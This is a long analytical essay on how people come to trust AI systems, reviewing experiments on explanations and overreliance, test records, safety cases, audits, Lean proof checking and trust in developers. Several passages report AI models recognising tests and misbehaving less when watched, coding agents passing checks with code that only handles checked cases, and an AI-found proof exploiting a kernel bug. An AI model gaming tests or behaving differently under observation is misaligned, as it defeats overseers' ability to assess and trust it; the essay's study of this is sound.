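In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They also told right answers from wrong ones at least as well as people who read arguments for and against. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones.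 Every kind of explanation seems to have helped somewhat, perhaps because these participants knew enough science to spot some bad steps. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points between groups could easily be chance.

Showing arguments on both sides still has an advantage if wrongly accepting an answer is the worse mistake, since participants who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Participants were poor judges of whether the full reasoning helped them. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. This may be partly because the reasoning seemed less helpful when the answer was wrong. If so, their dissatisfaction was a useful warning.

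In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim, such as a rumour that fact-checkers had investigated, or do more research first. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain of it, which they could check against the documents. Participants found the documents the most useful source whether the verdict was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate.

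In Warren and colleagues' study, people who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations rather than the documents. This could be because explanations increase trust, or because people who already trust a system see less need to check it. Either way, the explanations had the most influence on the people least likely to check them.

Making people more cautious about AI advice is easier than helping them tell good advice from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities in pictures. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlights on words with high model uncertainty, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but in general none improved people's ability to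 rely on the right answers and reject the wrong ones. In some conditions, participants became more confident after misjudging when to rely on the system.

Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Buçinca and colleagues found that this reduced overreliance, but it also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that picks the design users say they trust most might well pick one they perform worse with.

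### When explanations make mistakes easier to catch

Explanations sometimes reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so many people didn't check. For example, to check an explanation of an answer about a passage, people still had to read the passage.

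Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could see the mistake.

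The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones. Large mazes take a long time to solve, but following a coloured line through one is fairly quick. A written list of steps ("left, up, right, up") did not help people with medium mazes, since they had to trace every step themselves. Participants also overrelied less when a right answer earned them more money.

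Some invented numbers show how the trade-off works. Suppose that a right answer is worth 100 points, that solving a problem alone takes effort worth 40 points and always succeeds, and that an AI system is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepts every answer gets 80 points on average, and someone who solves every problem alone gets 60. A third person checks every answer and solves only the problems that the system got wrong. If each check costs 5 points and always reveals a mistake, this person gets

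100 − 5 − (0.2 × 40) = 87 points

Checking is then the best policy. If a check costs 20 points, the result falls to 72, and it is better to accept everything.

The same reasoning implies that people will check less as systems improve. If the system is right 95% of the time, accepting every answer yields 95 points, while checking, which deducts 5 points, yields only 93. It is then sensible for a user to let some mistakes through, as the recruiters with the more accurate system may have been doing. This is a problem if the mistakes harm other people. For example, a doctor may save ten minutes by not checking a diagnosis, but the patient suffers more than the doctor if it is wrong.

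An explanation's effect depends on how easily people can check the answer, rather than how easily they can read the explanation. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the justifications and the three paragraphs were both quick to read. The paragraphs came from the article itself, but participants who saw the justifications did not have the article they needed to verify them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When participants did open one, they spent about twice as long on the question. When the AI's answer was wrong, they answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24% if they had sources but did not open them. Participants chose whether to look, so the gap may be partly due to differences between those who looked and those who didn't.

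The heatmaps for circuit boards are an example of explanations that take little effort to check. Truss and colleagues took this example from an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which the heatmaps improved factory inspectors' detection of defects without slowing them down. A heatmap shows the inspector where to look, without proving that the board is faulty, and the inspector can then see whether a component is missing or crooked.

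The maze experiments were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A language model can give a wrong date without contradicting itself, and a reader could then study the explanation closely without finding the error. Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone, because they seldom let the person verify the answer.

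### Trustworthiness before trust

Designers may do better to aim at something other than raising trust if explanations raise it unreliably, and often in wrong answers as well as right ones. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) collect many researchers' claims that explainability increases trust, along with several experiments in which it had no effect or a negative one. They suggest that an explanation may fail to raise trust because the person already trusts the system completely, cannot understand or use the explanation, or learns from it that something is wrong with the system, as students in England did from the explanation of their exam grades.

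Kästner and colleagues conclude that designers should aim first at trustworthiness, and they give three reasons. The first is practical, because designers have a good deal of control over how well a system works but little over users' past experiences, their friends' opinions or the advertising they have seen. The second is moral, because a racist system for assessing defendants does harm if judges trust it, and a good system is usually better than a bad one even if people are slow to trust it. The third is that trust in a good system is more likely to last, because people's experience will tend to confirm it.

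On their unusual definition, a system is trustworthy to a particular person if it works properly and that person would be justified in believing that it does. A new cancer detector might therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about it. This is why they think explainability contributes to trustworthiness even if it does not increase trust. An accurate explanation could give the oncologist the missing justification.

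Kästner and colleagues regard this as a point about the theory of knowledge that psychological experiments cannot refute. I agree that experiments cannot determine what counts as a justification. But they can measure how often equally convincing explanations accompany wrong answers, which partly determines whether a given explanation provides a justification. The highlighted routes in the mazes gave people good grounds for accepting or rejecting an answer, while Theta's fluent paragraphs made people more confident mostly without giving them such grounds.

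The experiments support putting the quality of the system first. In Kim and colleagues' study, people who saw an explanation without sources accepted about 83% of the wrong answers. If people accepted wrong answers at that rate from a system that is wrong 10% of the time, they would accept about 8.3 wrong answers in every 100 answers. Showing sources instead of explanations, which lowered the acceptance rate to 68%, would reduce this to 6.8. Halving the system's error rate would reduce it to about 4.1, even if people became no better at spotting mistakes, because they would see fewer of them. The study's questions were unusually hard, so the exact figures would differ elsewhere.

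It is less clear that trust will follow. The residents in Vienna based their trust on who had built the app, and the participants in Sunny's small study accepted a worse system more readily when they could interpret it. Kästner and colleagues expect experience to correct such judgements over time, but the experiments are a poor test of that because Kim and colleagues' participants typically finished in about 15 minutes, and Vasconcelos and colleagues stopped telling people whether their answers were right after the training phase. People may not get the feedback they need in real use either. A driver soon learns that a satnav has chosen a bad route, but a bank that rejects an applicant may never learn that she would have repaid the loan.

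## What testing, audits and proof can establish

Most users of an AI system never learn how often it is wrong, so any basis their trust has comes from checks that other people have made. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust. The most common check is a test, and the best result a system can get is no failures.

### A clean test record

Suppose a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure. It may never fail, or it may fail rarely and have been lucky. If its failure rate is p and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others, then

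chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails 0.1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is about 5%, and any higher failure rate makes that chance smaller. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of such trials. Thirty good meals from Baron's alien recipe device, for example, would show only that fewer than about 10% of its recipes are bad.

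If people use the system a million times, a limit of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 failures, which might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for drug doses. Assessing the risk of rare disasters takes far longer records. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would have to cover about 300 million miles without one before we could conclude, with the same confidence, that it was at least as safe.

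The trials are often less independent than they look. If testers wrote 300 questions and rephrased each one ten times, a system that can answer one version can probably answer the other nine, so the 3,000 trials may show little more than 300 would. The limit on the failure rate would then be about 1%. Reporting only the best result also misleads. A developer that tests 1,000 versions of a model, each with a failure rate of 0.2%, can expect two or three of them to pass all 3,000 trials by luck. If it releases one of those and reports only that version's record, the true failure rate is twice the supposed limit of 0.1%.

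### When use differs from the tests

The limit applies to later use only if later use resembles the tests. For example, a system might never fail on the kinds of cases it was tested on, but fail on 10% of cases of a kind the testers left out. If that kind makes up 5% of real use, the system's overall failure rate is 0.5%, five times the limit, and more tests of the original kinds would never reveal this.

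OpenAI met this problem with a model trained to work on long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed during limited internal use in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured, and its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began to monitor the model's full sequence of actions before restoring limited access. This is a sensible way to improve tests, but it works only after something has gone wrong.

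Sometimes a system passes because the testers measured the wrong thing. Programming agents are often scored by the share of automatic checks their code passes, and an agent could pass every check by writing code that handles only the cases being checked. The 95% limit would then be correct for the contract "the code passes its checks", but users rely on the contract "the code works". More trials would make the measurement more precise, but they would not show whether the code works in other cases.

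A system that can tell when someone is testing it is harder to assess. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that language models sometimes recognise tests, and that they misbehave less when they do. Suppose an agent recognises 95% of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and cuts corners in 1% of all other tasks. In 3,000 tests, it would fail to recognise 150, and it would have about a 22% chance of getting through those without a failure. Its clean record would suggest a failure rate below 0.1%, but its rate in real use would be 1%. If it recognised every test, its record would always be clean. Testers can try to make tests look more like real work, or monitor real work instead.

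### Safety cases

A *safety case* is meant to give a reason to think that later use will resemble the tests, which a test record alone does not provide. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those that other safety-critical industries use.

A case might start with the claim that an AI agent cannot send data outside the company while it is in training. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the agent's computers have no route to the internet, that the agent cannot change their settings, and that staff would notice an attempt in time to stop it. Each needs its own evidence, such as a network inspection or a series of attempted break-outs. A critic can then challenge a particular step, perhaps by pointing out that the people who tried to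 break out were less skilled than the agent.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI also trained its most advanced models without live internet access, had its strongest models continually test the containment, and could stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Stopping a job quickly helps only once somebody has noticed a problem, so a safety case that relied on it would also need evidence that problems would be detected.

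In September the company had called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of AI capability. An argument about how today's model behaves may therefore not apply to its successor.

Safety cases have failed in older industries too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had missed the hazards that probably caused the fire. The company serving as independent adviser did not catch this. The safety case was meant to find faults, but the aircraft's good record had made people less inclined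 to look for them.

Much therefore depends on who judges a safety case. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. However conscientious these people may be, they all belong to the organisation that wants to release the model.

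### What auditors are allowed to see

Outside auditors do not have that interest, but they can examine only what the developer shows them. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

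Many AI safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

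Auditors need to talk to employees because they can test only for problems they have thought of. An employee may know which result worried the team, or which experiment somebody quietly dropped. If the company chooses whom the auditors may talk to, it can leave out those employees, even unintentionally. Still, the auditors can use some internal models and see some training processes, which people testing a released product cannot. NPR notes that outside evaluators have already helped people understand AI companies' work. One recent report, on how far Anthropic uses AI to develop its models faster, led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

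Independence also depends on money and careers. An assessor who hopes for another contract, or for a job at the company, has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cover disputes and the publication of findings.

Outsiders learn less from audits when companies choose which ones to publish. Suppose half of all audits find a serious problem and companies publish only the other half. Every published audit is then favourable, and each may be accurate about the system it covers. But a company's claim that its systems do well in audits would be worthless, because it could make the same claim however many unfavourable audits it had withheld. A favourable report is better evidence if the company committed to publishing the result before anyone knew what it was.

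The law now requires some disclosure. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its topics include risk assessment, security, incident response and the use of outside experts. Such a document gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but they need other evidence to judge whether the company meets it.

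### What transparency can and cannot do

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, that transparency alone does not show people whom to trust. Openness ends secrecy, but in her view the real threat to trust is deception, and an organisation can publish a great deal and still deceive. A large amount of information that people cannot sort or assess may leave them more confused. Transparency may even make published information less honest, since people who know the public will read their words have a reason to be evasive. O'Neill wanted people to be able to place trust intelligently, which requires information they can check and a chance to question those who provide it.

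An AI developer might publish 200 pages of test results with a new model. A hospital manager who reads them cannot tell which tests the developer left out or whether the included ones were hard, so a careless company's report could look much like a careful one's. She would learn more from one claim she could check, such as an error rate on patients like her own, if she were allowed to have someone repeat the measurement.

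O'Neill objects to disclosure that nobody can assess. That is no reason to withhold information from people who can assess it, and without disclosure experts would have nothing to question.

C. Thi Nguyen makes a different objection in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021). Experts often have good reasons that only other experts can appreciate. If they must justify every decision to the public, they may invent reasons that the public will accept, which is O'Neill's worry about deception. Or they may do only what they can justify in public, which makes their work worse. Nguyen accepts that transparency helps expose bias and corruption, so he thinks people have to weigh its harms against its benefits, not that experts should work in secret.

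AI evaluation seems open to the same distortion. An evaluator who has read thousands of a model's conversations may suspect that it is evasive about certain subjects before she can prove it with a score. If the published rules let her delay a release only when a score passes a threshold, she may keep the suspicion to herself. The developer would then look more accountable while using less of what she knows. One remedy is to let her explain her concerns in confidence to other experts who can judge them, though the public would then have to trust those experts.

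### Who vouches for the auditors

A hospital that relies on an auditor's report needs some reason to believe the auditor. OpenAI has announced its support for two relevant California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. But the hospital could also ask why it should believe whoever applies those standards.

Financial auditing has also faced the problem of who checks the auditors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other Enron work. Enron collapsed the next year, after its accounts turned out to be badly misleading. In 2002 the US Congress created a board to inspect auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board, and Congress oversees the commission.

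Every link in a chain of checks is open to doubt, so adding links cannot remove all doubt. Independent checks are more useful. If three auditors each miss a serious flaw 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If all three work from the same records, selected by the company, they may miss it for the same reason, and the chance that all three miss it could be close to 20%. A second auditor with separate access is therefore more useful than several who share the first auditor's access.

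Results can also expose a bad auditor. An auditor that approves a dangerous system will lose its reputation if the system does harm, the harm becomes public, and someone can trace it to the system. In practice, the chain of trust stops where people have good reason to think a false report would be discovered. That point may be hard to find for a new kind of AI system, with few past failures to learn from.

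### Accepting a proof from a stranger

People can rely on some outputs without trusting the system that produced them or anyone who has audited it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The next day, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error. None of the three had come with Lean code.

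A mathematician who uses Lean writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A wrong sign would normally make some step fail. Someone can therefore accept the theorem once the proof passes this check, without understanding the proof or trusting its author.

Mathematicians valued computer proof checking before AI systems wrote many proofs. No researcher can verify every result their work depends on, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told the foundation that mathematicians like that they can work with people they have never met. One person can plan a large proof and let strangers fill in the parts, because Lean will reject any part that does not work.

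The earlier rule for convincing explanations also applies to formal proofs. Nearly all correct proofs pass the check and almost no wrong ones do, so a pass enormously raises the odds that a proof is correct. A fluent explanation may accompany right and wrong answers about equally often, in which case it barely changes the odds that the answer is right.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what they think it means. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert can spot this error in two lines of code but may miss one like it in thousands.

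The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked them all. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable.

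The code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. One paper claimed a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but readers who saw that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code proved the main result.

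Even when a formal theorem states the intended result, its formal proof may differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the proof in English. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace steps in the argument. They also proved that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, but this result covers all possible texts, and people may still be able to check a particular translation.

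If the theorem's formal statement is right, Lean has checked a proof of it, even if the English proof differs from the formal one. But a mathematician who reads the English proof to learn *why* the theorem is true may be studying an argument that nobody has verified, and the English proof is then like an unfaithful explanation of a correct answer.

### Checking the checker

The kernel is also a program, and it can contain mistakes. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple procedure with whole numbers. Lean and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof was wrong and had exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days after Kumar published it, another researcher reduced the bug to a short proof of a plain falsehood, and Lean's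 developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. Paulson, who works on a rival system called Isabelle, knows of no case of one catching an error that a main kernel missed, and compares using them to towing a spare car everywhere when it breaks down too. The Collatz case supports this less than it seems to, because Nanoda had a different bug, which its developer had fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. An up-to-date copy of Nanoda would therefore have rejected the proof. De Moura concludes that a second checker still helps if people keep both up to date.

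However, the false proof did not pass by chance. An AI system that searches for any code Lean will accept may find a bug before it finds a proof, so the share of wrong proofs that pass could rise as these systems improve. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four that now come with Lean in addition to the official kernel. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that it is consistent, meaning roughly that it will not accept proofs of contradictions.

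The official Lean kernel checked that proof, which assumes that a standard theory of sets is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, so some assumption has to remain. The compiler and the computer could also be faulty. Proof therefore has a chain of trust too, but a much shorter one than an audit has. It ends in public programs and old, well-studied assumptions, none of which depends on the honesty of the proof's author.

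In practice, not everyone can use that chain. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. When the Xena post's author tried to check it, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to give him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

### Proofs about software

Programmers can use the same method on programs, as Claude did for the proof checker it wrote. Such proofs are slow for people to write. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

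A proof about a program guarantees only a narrow claim. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size does not show that the program computes the right answers, or what happens with a larger input. But it does cover every possible input up to that size, while 3,000 clean tests cover only the 3,000 inputs tested.

Formal proof works only where people can state exactly what they want. They can do this for theorems and for the absence of memory errors, but nobody has a formal statement of "this treatment is best for this patient" or "this agent serves its user's interests". A developer could prove that an agent never exceeds its budget without learning whether it spends the money well.

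### Whether scrutiny builds trust or replaces it

A mathematician who accepts a theorem because Lean checked the proof does not need to trust the system that found it. She would accept the same proof from a system she knew to be unreliable.

*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) defines trust in a system as willingness to rely on it with little or no monitoring. Under this definition, a hospital that checks every one of a system's diagnoses relies on it without trusting it. But if the hospital checks every diagnosis for three months, finds very few errors and then checks only one in 20, the early scrutiny has given it a reason to trust the system later.

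Using the same definition, Ferrario and Loi accept the claim that explainability fosters trust only if explanations justify the belief that a system is trustworthy, and this belief leads people to monitor it less. An explanation fails this test if it makes doctors stop checking the system without giving them a good reason to believe it is trustworthy, or if it gives them a good reason but they check as much as before.

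Ferrario and Loi think that explanations are unlikely to foster trust in this sense among the doctors who use a system, because reading the explanation for each diagnosis is a way of monitoring the system. They think explanations are more likely to foster trust among patients, who depend on the doctor and the system as a pair. If explanations help the doctor catch the system's errors, the pair becomes more reliable, and patients have less reason to ask for a second opinion. The public can then trust the use of AI only if it can trust users to keep monitoring the AI to some extent.

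This depends on whether explanations help doctors catch errors. In several of the experiments described earlier, explanations made people accept more wrong answers. If they have the same effect on a doctor using an AI system, patients would have less reason to trust the doctor and system together than if the system gave no explanations.

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that explanations do moral good only if the people making decisions think critically about them, which requires a questioning attitude. Trust, as Nguyen describes it, is a disposition to put such questions out of mind. An organisation that wants its staff both to examine a system's explanations and to trust the system is therefore asking them for incompatible attitudes.

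A person can question an AI system at one time and rely on it without question at another, as a climber inspects a rope on the ground and stops thinking about it on the rock face. The greater danger is that the person never goes back to questioning the system. One of the sleep professionals Kraft and colleagues studied ended up looking only at the places the AI system had marked, and so could no longer notice what it missed. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, which shows screeners when they have stopped looking. A hospital could plant known errors among an AI system's suggestions for the same purpose.

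*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* also suggests that different people could hold the two attitudes. Auditors would question the system and study its explanations, while doctors used it without stopping to doubt each result. If it malfunctioned, the explanations could still help investigators find out why. The doctors would check less themselves and depend instead on the auditors and on the company that decides what the auditors may see.

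## Whether trust in AI is trust in its makers

Someone who uses a chatbot at home usually has even less evidence about the system than a doctor who relies on auditors to check one. They have probably never read an audit, and much of what they know about the product comes from the company that sells it. This lends some support to the view that trust in an AI system is really trust in whoever built it. Sutrop holds this view, and Al comes close to it.

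### The argument from makers' intentions

The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether someone deserves trust depends on their motives.
2. Present AI systems have no motives, or cannot show users what their motives are.
3. The makers of AI systems do have motives, and these shape what the systems do.
4. Most users cannot check a system themselves, so they depend on what its makers say about it.
5. Therefore trust in an AI system is trust in its makers' intentions.

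The view that trust in AI is trust in its makers starts from the same idea as the category mistake argument, but it redirects people's trust to the makers instead of implying that there is nothing to trust.

The conclusion has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that good reason to think a company means well is reason enough to trust its product. The weak version is that a user needs this as well as other things, such as evidence that the product works. The premises do not support the strong version, because even if trust depends on motives, it may also depend on skill. For example, few people would let a well-meaning parent without surgical training operate on them.

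"Intentions" also covers both makers' honesty, which users need when they depend on what makers say, and the aim of benefiting users, which matters when they depend on what a system will do. A casino can publish the exact odds on a slot machine designed to take its customers' money, and a start-up devoted to its users can still exaggerate what its product can do. Someone who only wants to know an error rate needs the maker to be honest, but someone who gives an agent access to her email and bank account also needs the maker to have designed it for her benefit.

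### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues developed the fullest version of the weak claim. They accept that an AI assistant lacks the psychology to betray anyone in the full sense. But they think people can still trust one, because nobody can be certain what such a complex and independent system will do. Users may trust the assistant, its developer or both, and they expect each to have *competence*, the ability to do what it is supposed to do, and *alignment* with the user's values and interests. Alignment combines the qualities that Mayer and his co-authors called integrity and benevolence. The table gives an example of how each expectation can fail, adapted from the paper.

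| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | A user lets it manage her money and knows too little about finance to notice its mistakes. | It learned medicine from an internet forum for laypeople, and its advice is convincing but unsafe. |
| Developer | A company builds an assistant for medical use without consulting doctors. | A company designs a travel assistant to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for this. |

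The two columns overlap, since one could also call the assistant that learned from the forum incompetent. The rows differ more clearly, because the forum assistant gives advice its developer never wanted, while the travel assistant does exactly what its developer wanted.

On this account, an assistant deserves trust if it is competent and aligned, which requires a developer with the skill, motives and commitments to make it so. The motive requirement seems too strong. A company that cares only about money might still build an assistant that serves its users well, because otherwise they would leave or a regulator would fine it. Like Potter's sexist employer, it would behave well for as long as the pressure lasted. Users need some reason to expect the company to keep serving them well, and either good motives or lasting pressure would give them one.

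To help users judge whether their trust is justified, Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels:

- **Design.** Developers should research safety, test the assistant throughout development, and study how people behave with it. A friendly manner might help a child work with an AI tutor, for example, but it should not make the child overrate the tutor.
- **Company practice.** Developers should publish the principles they follow and have teams that did not build the assistant test it. They should also make claims precise enough for someone to show that they are false.
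- **Outside governance.** Governments, standards bodies, auditors and civil society should hold developers to account and give users a way to seek redress.

Each level compensates for weaknesses in the one before. Designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once an assistant is in use, such as what it will do when another user's assistant is trying to buy the same concert tickets. Company practices may give way to commercial pressure. Manzini and colleagues also note that a company can improve its reputation as soon as it signs up to a set of principles, while breaking them often has few consequences. They do not expect evidence from all three levels to amount to proof. They leave open how much testing is enough and whose interests an assistant should serve when its user wants to harm someone.

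All six authors worked at Google, which makes AI assistants, five of them at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The paper lists these affiliations on its first page, but its statement on how the authors' backgrounds may have shaped the work discusses their reliance on Western philosophy and not their employer. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and pure self-interest would be unlikely to lead them to call for outside oversight of developers. Still, by the paper's own reasoning, readers should consider competing incentives when developers' employees discuss how far a developer's documents should reassure people.

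### Confidence without knowing anyone's motives

Patients arriving at a hospital for the first time know nothing about the staff's motives, but they may still expect good care because laws, professional norms and certification give the staff reasons to provide it. Manzini and colleagues, following earlier philosophers, call this attitude *confidence*, or "assured reliance". It rests on outside rules and guarantees, not on past behaviour or beliefs about anyone's motives.

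They also report an argument that confidence is often a better attitude than trust, because trusting people makes one vulnerable to them. Someone who cannot find out another party's motives, and whose interests may well conflict with that party's, should want guarantees that reduce the need for trust. Most people are in this position with AI companies. The argument also implies that evidence can replace trust. If a developer demonstrates that its assistant meets a certain standard, users do not have to take the developer's word for it.

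Bank deposits show how a guarantee can replace trust, up to a limit. In the United States, a government-backed scheme repays savers up to $250,000 each if an insured bank fails. Someone with $10,000 in such a bank can therefore expect her deposit back whether its managers are careful or greedy, but someone with $1 million there has reason to care. Similarly, the intentions of an AI's makers would matter for whatever guarantees don't cover. At present that is a great deal, so the weak version of the argument has considerable force. Guarantees also depend on whoever enforces them, so the enforcers need to be checked too, a familiar problem in auditing.

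### Whether people judge systems by their makers

People seem to take makers' motives into account. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant and proposed three bases for trust in automation. *Performance* is what the machine does and how reliably. *Process* is how it works. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, including whether they meant it to benefit the user. Tests give people information about performance, and explanations give them information about process. In the experiment, trust fell when a pump developed faults, although the plant's purpose had not changed. Purpose is therefore at most one of several influences on trust, whereas the argument from makers' intentions treats it as the only one.

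The Vienna study mentioned earlier, by Florian Cech and Matthias Wagner, is an example of purpose outweighing process, since the residents cared more about who had built the carbon-footprint app than about how it worked. They may have been judging motives when they preferred researchers to a company, but people also see researchers as skilled and careful. The residents had also helped design the app, which would make most people more inclined to trust it.

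The interviews in *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) have the same ambiguity. Users of an app that identifies birds did not know how it worked or how its developers had made it. They believed in its integrity because it came from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, which has a long history of bird research and conservation. One said the lab does "excellent, excellent stuff", which sounds more like praise for its competence than for its motives. The users judged the app's ability by their own experience with it and by its popularity.

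Opinion surveys show that people trust some kinds of organisation much more than others. In *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), 67% of respondents trusted universities and research centres at least somewhat to ensure that AI is used beneficially, but only 35% trusted social media companies. When asked about ways to increase trust, 76% thought it important for a national authority to introduce laws on ethical standards for AI.

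American researchers have measured trust in AI companies separately from trust in AI. The 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey included statements about whether the creators of AI put safety over profits. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the survey to study support for regulation. People who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, while people who trusted the government more were more inclined to. People may see less need for rules when they think well of the makers, but the results could also reflect more general political views about business and government.

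Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 Chinese users in early 2025 about their trust in two competing systems, DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and ChatGPT, which is American. They measured *cognitive trust* (in a system's competence and reliability) and *affective trust* (emotional connection, including willingness to share feelings and ideas with the system). They also asked how much respondents trusted the Chinese government and its AI policies. In the table, "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average, and all scores are on a five-point scale.

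| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, low trust in government | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive trust, high trust in government | 3.81 | 3.62 | +0.19 |
| Affective trust, low trust in government | 3.20 | 3.11 | +0.09 |
| Affective trust, high trust in government | 3.68 | 3.25 | +0.43 |

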